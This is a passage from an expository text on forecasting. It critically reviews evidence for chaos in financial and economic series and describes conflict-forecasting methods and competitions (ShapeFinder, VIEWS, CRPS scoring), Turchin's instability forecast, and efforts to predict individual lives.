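But the competition was easier than the problem that economists face. The only chaotic series was noise-free and came from the logistic map with r = 3.57, where chaos has barely begun. The estimated exponent was about 0.013 with 2,000 values, so a small error would take some 50 steps to double, and the series is almost a repeating cycle. Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that they should ideally have included a noisy chaotic series. Their results therefore show that the neural network method can avoid false alarms from changing volatility, but give little evidence of whether it would detect chaos under the amount of noise found in real prices.

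Even a correct finding of chaos would not show where the chaos came from. Barnett and colleagues pointed out that chaotic weather could affect prices through an economy that is itself linear. They recommended using the tests in sequence, starting with BDS or Kaplan's test to rule out linear processes, then White's test to rule out changing volatility as the explanation, and finally the computationally demanding search for a positive Lyapunov exponent.

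### Forecasts against a random walk

A forecaster can avoid much of this argument by testing whether past patterns predict the next price better than the last price does, since the last price is the best forecast of a random walk. Diebold and Nason (1989), in *Nonparametric exchange rate prediction?*, ran this test on ten major exchange rates against the dollar. They used weekly rates from after 1973, when the main currencies were floating, and fitted a regression to the nearest past patterns, much as an S-map does. The method did not improve on the random walk in the weeks they had held back from the fitting.

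This result is strong evidence against simple chaos in exchange rates. A chaotic rule with few variables should have been visible in hundreds of exact weekly values, which is more data than most ecologists have. The result is also consistent with the dependence that the BDS test finds, if past prices predict the size of the next price change but not its direction.

Not every study agreed. Hong and Lee (2003) cited seven that found some evidence that past exchange rates help to predict future changes. LeBaron himself found that a week's change in a price tends to carry over into the next week more strongly when recent volatility is low:

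next return = f(recent volatility) × latest return + shock

Here f falls as volatility rises. This nonlinear rule gave small improvements in forecasts of weekly exchange rates on new data. Forecasts made in low-volatility weeks are therefore slightly better, just as forecasts from some states of the logistic map are. In *Revisiting Non-Parametric Exchange Rate Prediction*, Gradojevic and Caric re-examined Diebold and Nason's method on six Canadian dollar rates from 1987 to 2004. They questioned whether past rates were the right inputs and proposed a model based on measures of trading activity instead.

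Output and other measures of the whole economy were no easier to forecast. Nonlinear models fit these series better than linear ones in some respects, partly because recessions behave differently from expansions. But LeBaron reported that two 1993 studies found little gain from nonlinear forecasts when tested on data outside the fitted period. These series usually have 100 to 800 values, and LeBaron thought the patterns found earlier might not have been stable.

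LeBaron also looked for local instability in daily trading volume and volatility on the New York Stock Exchange from 1962 to 1988. A single linear model of the two together was stable. When he fitted separate models to four kinds of day, however, small differences could grow from one day to the next if volume was low. On quiet days with low volume, a volume 1% higher was followed by a squared price change about 1.9% lower the next day. The growth does not continue, because the difference in volume shrinks by nearly half each day. He did not regard this as chaos, but it suggests that the market's response to a shock depends on how busy trading is.

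### A claim of chaos in commodity prices

Claims of chaos in markets continue to appear. In *Entropy and Chaos-Based Modeling of Nonlinear Dependencies in Commodity Markets*, Georgescu and Kinnunen (2025) estimated Lyapunov exponents by the direct method and calculated correlation dimensions for the daily prices of gold, silver, oil and natural gas from 2020 to 2024.

| Commodity | Lyapunov exponent | Correlation dimension |
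|---|---|---|
| Oil | 0.228 | 3.35 |
| Silver | 0.227 | 3.01 |
| Gold | 0.226 | 1.14 |
| Natural gas | 0.223 | 1.37 |

They read the positive exponents as evidence of deterministic chaos in all four markets. But the direct method often gives positive exponents for noise, and they did not compare their results with those from surrogate data, so changing volatility could have produced the same values. Volatility changed a great deal during the period, which included the pandemic and the energy crisis of 2022. The four exponents also differ by only about 2%, although gold and natural gas are very different markets. The similarity probably reflects the method, which would give much the same result for four series of similar length that are mostly noise.

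The gold figures have implausible consequences. By Takens's theorem, an attractor with a dimension of 1.14 would mean that four successive returns determine the next one. Five years of trading give about 1,250 daily returns, so the closest earlier pattern would typically lie only 0.2% of the attractor's width away. With an exponent of 0.226, the horizon formula then implies useful forecasts of gold about 28 trading days ahead. Georgescu and Kinnunen did not test any forecasts, and forecasting even the next day's return would have been a far more convincing test than the exponents.

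They also estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one series reduces uncertainty about another and cannot be negative. Their estimates were negative for five of the six pairs of commodities, reaching −0.67, and they attributed this to estimation error. The only positive estimate was 0.65, for gold and silver. Those two metals do move together, as ordinary correlations also show, but the error in the method was as large as this main result.

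### Traders remove the patterns they find

Forecasting a price differs from forecasting vole numbers because people can make money by trading on a price forecast, and their trading changes the price. Suppose a share costs $100 and some pattern reliably means it will reach $101 next week. Traders who know the pattern will buy today at any price up to nearly $101. Their buying raises today's price, leaving little or no rise for next week, and the pattern disappears. A test on old records can't reveal this problem, because nobody was trading on the pattern when those prices were set.

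LeBaron used the pound-dollar exchange rate to show how little predictability a market can contain. A trader who knew only the direction of each week's change between 1974 and 1992 would have earned about 1% a week, or 68% a year with compounding, and at least 30% a year even if every trade had cost 0.5%. Estimating a Lyapunov exponent reliably requires good short-range forecasts whose decline can be measured, and these would probably be worth even more. LeBaron thought it unlikely that any financial series is that predictable. The scarcity of chaos in prices is therefore weak evidence about the underlying economy, since prices would already reflect any chaotic influence that people could forecast.

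Trading does not remove every predictable pattern from prices. A pattern can survive if it is worth less than the cost of trading on it, which LeBaron put at under 0.1% for a currency trade. Larger patterns may survive if exploiting them is risky. Several studies found some predictive power in technical trading rules, such as buying whenever the price is above its long-term average. The gains were greatest in currency markets, where they exceeded reasonable estimates of trading costs. If many traders follow such a rule, their buying can push the price further above its average, so the forecast may be partly self-fulfilling for a time.

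Volatility also remains predictable. Knowing that next week will be turbulent does not tell a trader whether to buy or sell, so ordinary buying and selling cannot remove the pattern. Volatility forecasts help banks decide how much money to hold against losses.

Some biological forecasts also change people's behaviour. A forecast of plentiful salmon may attract more boats, and a forecast of a severe epidemic may persuade people to stay at home. But the salmon and the virus don't react to the forecast, and fishery managers can include the expected catch in their models. In a market, almost everyone whose behaviour matters can read the forecast or make a similar one, and has a financial reason to respond.

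### Policies and institutions change the rules

Governments and central banks also change the rules that a forecaster is trying to learn. Exchange rates before 1973 are a poor guide to later ones because governments held them nearly fixed. The weekly pound series that LeBaron used therefore starts in 1974 and has fewer than 1,000 values. Forty years of quarterly output has 160 values, and taxes, banking rules and central bank methods may all have changed in that time.

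More frequent measurement doesn't solve this problem. A year of share trades may supply a million prices but no complete business cycle. Older records cover more cycles, but from economies that worked differently. Ecologists face the same choice between short and long records when climate or harvesting changes, but governments can change economic rules overnight.

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may fail when the policy changes, because households and firms base their decisions on what they expect the government to do. For example, a model fitted to how spending responded to occasional tax cuts may mispredict the response to regular cuts that people anticipate.

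LeBaron noted that the way economists measure the economy may change over time along with the economy itself. When Barnett and colleagues applied their five tests to the money supply in 1995, the results depended on the test, the length of the record and the formula that combined different kinds of money into a single index. Ecologists have a comparable problem if a survey changes its traps, but they can still count each vole as one animal, whereas economists have to decide how much a savings account counts as money.

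## Armed conflict, political unrest and individual lives

Governments and aid agencies want early warning of wars, and some now use forecasts based on past patterns of violence. The main data source is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group whose monthly counts of deaths from organised violence start in 1989 and come mostly from news reports. Like many ecological records, these series are short and contain counting errors. They also consist mostly of zeros. About 87% of country-months have no recorded deaths in conflicts that involve a government, and for areas about 55 km across, the share is 99% or more.

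### Matching the shape of past violence

Simplex projection compares a recent pattern with past ones value by value, which works poorly if the same sequence of events can unfold at different speeds. Schincariol's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Instability* (Trinity College Dublin, 2026), gives the example of the Second Congo War and the Bosnian War. In both, deaths surged, paused, then rose to a much higher level, although the wars had different causes and triggers.

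Dynamic time warping measures the distance between two series while allowing for differences in timing. Suppose that monthly deaths in a current conflict are 0, 10, 50, 10, 0. One past conflict had the same burst a month later (0, 0, 10, 50, 10), and another had no burst (0, 10, 10, 10, 0). The month-by-month differences add up to 100 for the first and 40 for the second, so the conflict without a burst wrongly looks more similar.

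Dynamic time warping lets a month in one sequence match several months in the other. The first months must match each other, as must the last, and the matching can never go backwards in time. The distance is the smallest total difference that any such matching can achieve. A computer finds it by filling in a table in which each cell is

D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1)

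Here aᵢ is month i of the current conflict and bⱼ is month j of the past one. For the current conflict (rows) and the delayed burst (columns), the table is:

| | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **10** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| **50** | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| **10** | 70 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| **0** | 70 | 70 | 50 | 90 | 10 |

The distance is 10, the figure in the bottom right corner. The matching with the smallest total difference runs through the zeros. It pairs the first month of the current conflict with two quiet months, then pairs the bursts with each other, and only the last month adds to the distance. The distance to the conflict without a burst is still 40, because the closest match for a month with 50 deaths is a month with 10, so the conflict with the delayed burst is now the closer match.

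ShapeFinder, a method Schincariol developed with Thomas Chadefaux and another colleague, searches the historical record for the sequences most similar to the latest one and collects what followed each. It then groups these continuations into scenarios and gives each a probability. If seven of ten matches led to calm and three to about 500 deaths a month, an aid agency learns more from those two scenarios than from their average of 150, which matches neither. The agency can also look up the ten past cases and judge whether they are relevant.

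Flexible matching can lose information about timing. If a past war went through the same stages twice as fast, it may help predict what comes next but not when. The record also contains few large wars, and the more a forecaster stretches sequences to fit one another, the more likely they are to match by chance. Only tests on later data can show whether the flexibility helps.

Chadefaux (2021), in *A shape-based approach to conflict forecasting*, forecast monthly deaths in wars involving governments with a lower mean squared error than the benchmark of a forecasting competition. Schincariol reports that versions of ShapeFinder that use only past deaths did better than models with hundreds of variables. ShapeFinder also forecast migration better than standard statistical models and neural networks, though adding other variables helped little unless the method used them dynamically.

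*The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) extended the method to maps. Each pattern covers a block of grid cells over several months. The distance between two patterns is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution of deaths into the other by moving deaths through space and time. Many of the patterns look like a tree, with steady violence in one cell or a small cluster (the trunk) and short-lived outbreaks in the cells around it (the branches).

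Schincariol compared ShapeFinder's forecasts with those of the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a leading public system that combines many machine-learning models. Along the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells and ShapeFinder in each of eight, while the true number of such cells was seven. This is one selected example, but Schincariol also found ShapeFinder more accurate overall across Africa and the Middle East. However, a complex system isn't necessarily hard to beat, as the VIEWS team's own competitions show.

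### Forecasting changes in violence

The VIEWS team, based at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, ran its first competition in 2020. Entrants predicted in advance the monthly changes in deaths from armed conflict in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021. In *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) reported that models could beat a baseline over a period of months, and that an ensemble of all entries did significantly better than the average entry. But even sophisticated models failed to predict violence that spread to new regions or suddenly eased.

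Three years later the organisers gave a less positive summary. A rule that always forecast no change had beaten most of the models on common measures of error. The two accounts are compatible, since a few good entries are enough to show that some change is predictable. "No change" is also an unusually strong baseline when most places remain at peace.

The organisers of a second competition, in 2023–24, instead asked for a full probability distribution, submitted as up to 1,000 possible death counts for each place and month. The most likely number of deaths in a peaceful country next month is nearly always zero, even if war is a real danger. An average is not much more useful. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2, but an aid agency would prepare for them differently.

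*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the 24 entries from 13 teams. The teams had data up to April 2024 and submitted forecasts in late June for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, either for every country or for grid cells in Africa and the Middle East. Because a single year might be unusual, teams also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using only data up to the previous October.

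### Scoring a probability forecast

The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(x) be the forecast probability that deaths will be x or fewer, and let y be the number that actually occur. The score is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecast consists of a single number, the CRPS is simply the size of its error.

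Hegre and colleagues illustrate the score with two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101 deaths. Forecast B gives a 50% chance of no deaths and a 50% chance of 120 deaths. If nobody dies, A scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01 and B scores 0.5² × 120 = 30. If 101 people die, A scores 0.9² × 101 = 81.81 and B again scores 30.

Which forecaster does better over time depends on how often war breaks out. A averages 41.4 if it happens half the time and 9.1 if it happens one time in ten, while B averages 30 in both cases. Forecasters get the best expected CRPS by stating the probabilities they believe, so they cannot expect to gain by exaggerating or hiding a danger.

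Of the two secondary scores, one rewarded a high probability for the correct range of deaths, such as 101 to 250, and the other rewarded narrow 90% intervals that still contained the outcome.

### Baselines that were hard to beat

Hegre and colleagues compared the entries with several baseline forecasts. One always forecast zero deaths, and another added a little random variation to the death count from the last observed month. A third, "conflictology", treated the death counts from the past 12 months in the same country as 12 equally likely outcomes, and a fourth drew values at random from the past 20 years in any country. The table gives their average CRPS for countries.

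| Baseline | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past 12 months, same country | 9.2 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Past 20 years, any country | 22.5 | 120.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| Always zero | 23.0 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Last observed month | 9.5 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |

In 2019, a relatively quiet year, forecasts based on a country's own recent history were by far the most accurate. In 2022 they were slightly less accurate than the "always zero" forecast, which assumes permanent peace. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine came four months after the data for that year's forecasts ended, and the war in Ethiopia also became much deadlier. Ethiopia and Ukraine account for nine of the ten largest errors of the "always zero" forecast between 2018 and 2023.

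Repeating the last observed month as the forecast did worst in 2023, when its average score was more than 12 times that of "always zero". This was probably because the data ended in October 2022, at the height of fighting in Ethiopia, and the warring parties agreed a truce in early November. The method therefore forecast a year of extreme violence in a country where the war had just ended. Using the last 12 months instead of one made the forecast far less sensitive to an unusual final month.

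The organisers added conflictology on the scoring committee's advice after the competition had begun, so it was not an official benchmark. One team, Drauz and Becker, had already built its entry on the same idea.

According to PRIO, the Oslo institute, the conflictology baseline led the rankings for both countries and grid cells in February 2025, partway through the forecast period. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts*, the entry by Randahl and Vegelius, was close behind for countries. Their observed Markov model (2024) assigns each country to a conflict state according to its recent deaths and forecasts from that state. For grid cells, the closest entry came from a team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich.

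Forecasts based on recent history did well partly because most deaths occur in wars that are already under way. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) gives death counts for August 2024 to July 2025, nearly the same period as the competition. Conflict deaths occurred in 77 countries, with 57,166 in Ukraine and 17,427 in Israel and Palestine together. Both wars had begun before the teams' data ended, so any forecast that assumed they would continue had a large advantage.

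### Better at where than when

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes the Munich team's entry. One set of decision trees estimates the probability of any deaths in a grid cell, and another estimates the number of deaths if there are any. If the probability is 3%, the forecast consists of 970 zeros and 30 draws from the second set. The entry ranked first among the teams for grid cells over the competition period. That ranking compares only the teams' entries, so it does not show whether the trees also outperformed conflictology.

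In the forecasts for earlier years, the trees did beat all the baselines on the main score. The table compares their average CRPS with that of each year's best baseline.

| Year | Trees | Best baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 5% |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.131 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.223 | 4% |

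The trees' advantage over the baselines almost disappeared in the two deadliest years. In those years a few cells with thousands of deaths dominate the average, and neither the trees nor the baselines gave much weight to tolls that high. Simulations by Mittermaier and colleagues suggested that even small differences in the score reflect real improvements in places with conflict, but an agency that most needed warning of a new war gained little.

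The tree-based forecasts were better at identifying dangerous places than at timing the violence in them. For one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the forecast draws were zero, but many people died. Elsewhere, the forecasts showed similar risk across a cluster of cells near an active conflict, but violence reached only some of them.

Poverty, terrain and political institutions change too slowly to show in which month fighting will start. Records of past conflict deaths are often the only detailed data that change quickly. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, Von der Maase (2025) trained a neural network only on these records, treating monthly maps of deaths like the frames of a film. The network forecast violence up to 36 months ahead and did better than an earlier version of VIEWS that used many other inputs. Von der Maase suggests that past deaths may also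 reflect events that are poorly measured, such as broken ceasefires or the collapse of local authority.

Delay embedding relies on a similar idea, since past hare counts carry information about uncounted lynx. But Takens's theorem requires fixed rules and no outside shocks, and wars meet neither condition. A successful forecast from past deaths is therefore not evidence that wars are chaotic.

PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) names Britain, Germany and Canada as governments that use conflict forecasts, though for political reasons they seldom tell the researchers how they use them. Canada's defence department has since started its own forecasting challenge. If a warning prompts action that prevents a war, the forecast will look wrong, as with other forecasts that change behaviour.

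### Turchin's forecast of an unstable decade

Conflict forecasters look months ahead, but in 2010 Peter Turchin, the ecologist who studied northern voles, predicted in a short letter to *Nature* that instability in the United States and Western Europe was likely to grow in the following decade. He had turned from animal populations to history in the late 1990s, looking for the causes of long waves of political violence.

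He built on the work of the sociologist Jack Goldstone, who had explained revolutions by population growth and its effects on ordinary people, elites and the state. In Turchin's version, when workers are plentiful, wages fall behind the growth of the economy. Employers and owners get richer, so more people become wealthy or educated enough to seek positions of power. The number of such positions hardly grows, and the disappointed candidates turn against the established order. Turchin combined these pressures in an index of political stress:

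stress = popular discontent × competition among elites × weakness of the state

Each factor combines measurable quantities, such as relative wages, the share of the population in their twenties, and public debt. Because the factors are multiplied together, moderate increases in all of them produce a large increase in stress. If all three increase by 50%, stress rises to about 3.4 times its original level.

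The letter cited stagnating wages, widening inequality, a surplus of graduates with advanced degrees and rising public debt. It also relied on a shorter cycle in which political violence in the United States had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020.

Turchin and Andrey Korotayev assessed the forecast in 2020 using an archive of political events compiled from news reports. They found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply over the decade in the United States, Britain and several other Western European countries, and concluded that the forecast had been right. The forecast deserves some credit, because Turchin published it ten years in advance and a baseline that assumed no change from the previous decade would have missed the rise.

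A single success is limited evidence for the theory, however. If peaks come once every 50 years, a forecaster who picked a decade at random would be right one time in five. The correct forecast therefore multiplies the odds in favour of Turchin's theory by five if the theory made a peak certain, and by less if it did not. A reader who had given the theory a 10% chance beforehand should now give it at most about 36%. The letter also set no threshold for instability and gave no probability, and Turchin himself helped to judge the outcome.

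The 50-year rhythm is based on three peaks, and the peak it implies for about 1820 did not occur. Many historians doubt that societies follow general laws, or that researchers can reduce past societies to comparable numbers without losing what made each one different. Protests also increased during the 2010s in many countries outside the West, where wages, elites and public finances were very different. Social media or the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis might explain this shared rise just as well as Turchin's slow pressures do.

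Turchin distinguishes slow pressures, which researchers can measure, from triggers such as a police killing or a disputed election, which they cannot predict, and he did not claim to forecast particular events. Conflict forecasters can similarly identify the places at risk but not the month when conflict will break out. A fair test of his approach would need forecasts for many countries, including some that he expected to stay calm, with thresholds and probabilities fixed in advance.

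### Predicting individual lives

Wars and political crises are rare, so forecasters have few cases to learn from. Social scientists have followed thousands of individual people in detail, which should make their lives easier to forecast. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results were published in 2020, using a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000.

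Researchers had surveyed the families when the child was born and at ages one, three, five and nine. The organisers gave the teams these data, nearly 13,000 variables on each of 4,242 families, along with outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The teams had to predict six outcomes for families whose results the organisers kept back. The six outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the main carer had taken part in job training.

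The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. They measured accuracy as the share of variance explained, with zero meaning no better than always predicting the average. The best entries explained about 20% for material hardship and grades, and only about 5% for the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variance reduces the typical error by 11%, and explaining 5% reduces it by less than 3%.

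The baseline was a regression with four variables, which were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries were only slightly better. Teams using very different methods made predictions that were closer to one another than to what happened. A better algorithm was therefore unlikely to help much, because the data apparently either lacked the information needed to tell the families apart or covered too few families, only a few thousand, to reveal it.

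Later work used far larger records. At the end of 2023, Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and their colleagues published life2vec, a transformer trained on Danish registers covering about six million people. It treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change in income, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. The team used records up to the end of 2015 to predict whether people aged 35 to 65 would die in the following four years. In a test group in which half had died, about 78% of the model's predictions were right, a higher share than for the other methods the team tried.

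That accuracy would mean much less in the whole population, where few people of this age die in any four years. Suppose that 1.5% do, and that the network correctly classifies 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. Only about one in 20 of the deaths it predicted would occur. The predictions would still be informative, because the people predicted to die would have more than three times the average risk.

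Life2vec does not show that the Fragile Families teams only needed more data, because the two projects predicted different outcomes. Death often follows an illness already in medical records, while an eviction may depend on a landlord's decision. The projects also measured success differently, so life2vec's 78% accuracy is not comparable with the 20% of variance explained in the Fragile Families project.

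### Chance or missing data?

Salganik and several colleagues, led by Ian Lundberg, later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why predictions had failed. In a 2024 article they separated two sources of error. Learning error comes from too small a sample or the wrong form of model, and more families or a better method would reduce it. Irreducible error would remain even with unlimited families and the best possible method, if the variables stayed the same.

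But irreducible error can have causes other than chance. Some of it comes from things the survey left out or measured too crudely, such as a grandparent's help with homework. More questions could reduce that part. Another part comes from events after the last survey. If a parent dies when the child is 12, no questionnaire at age nine could have recorded the death, although a doctor may already have known of an illness.

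The same problem occurs in forecasts of war. Mittermaier and colleagues point out that some apparent randomness may come from missing information about what the main actors intend. Schincariol's account of the Second Congo War gives an example. The war began after President Kabila turned against Rwanda and Uganda, the countries that had helped him to power. To a forecaster working from monthly death counts, this was a random shock, though it may not have surprised Kabila's closest advisers.

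Chaos makes it even harder to separate error caused by chance from error caused by missing data. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, with no element of chance, yet past the forecast horizon no feasible measurement would remove the error. Forecasters can add a new kind of data and check whether predictions improve for people or months left out when the model was fitted. If predictions improve, some of the error came from missing data. If they do not, the test cannot show whether the cause is chance or relevant data that the forecasters have not found.
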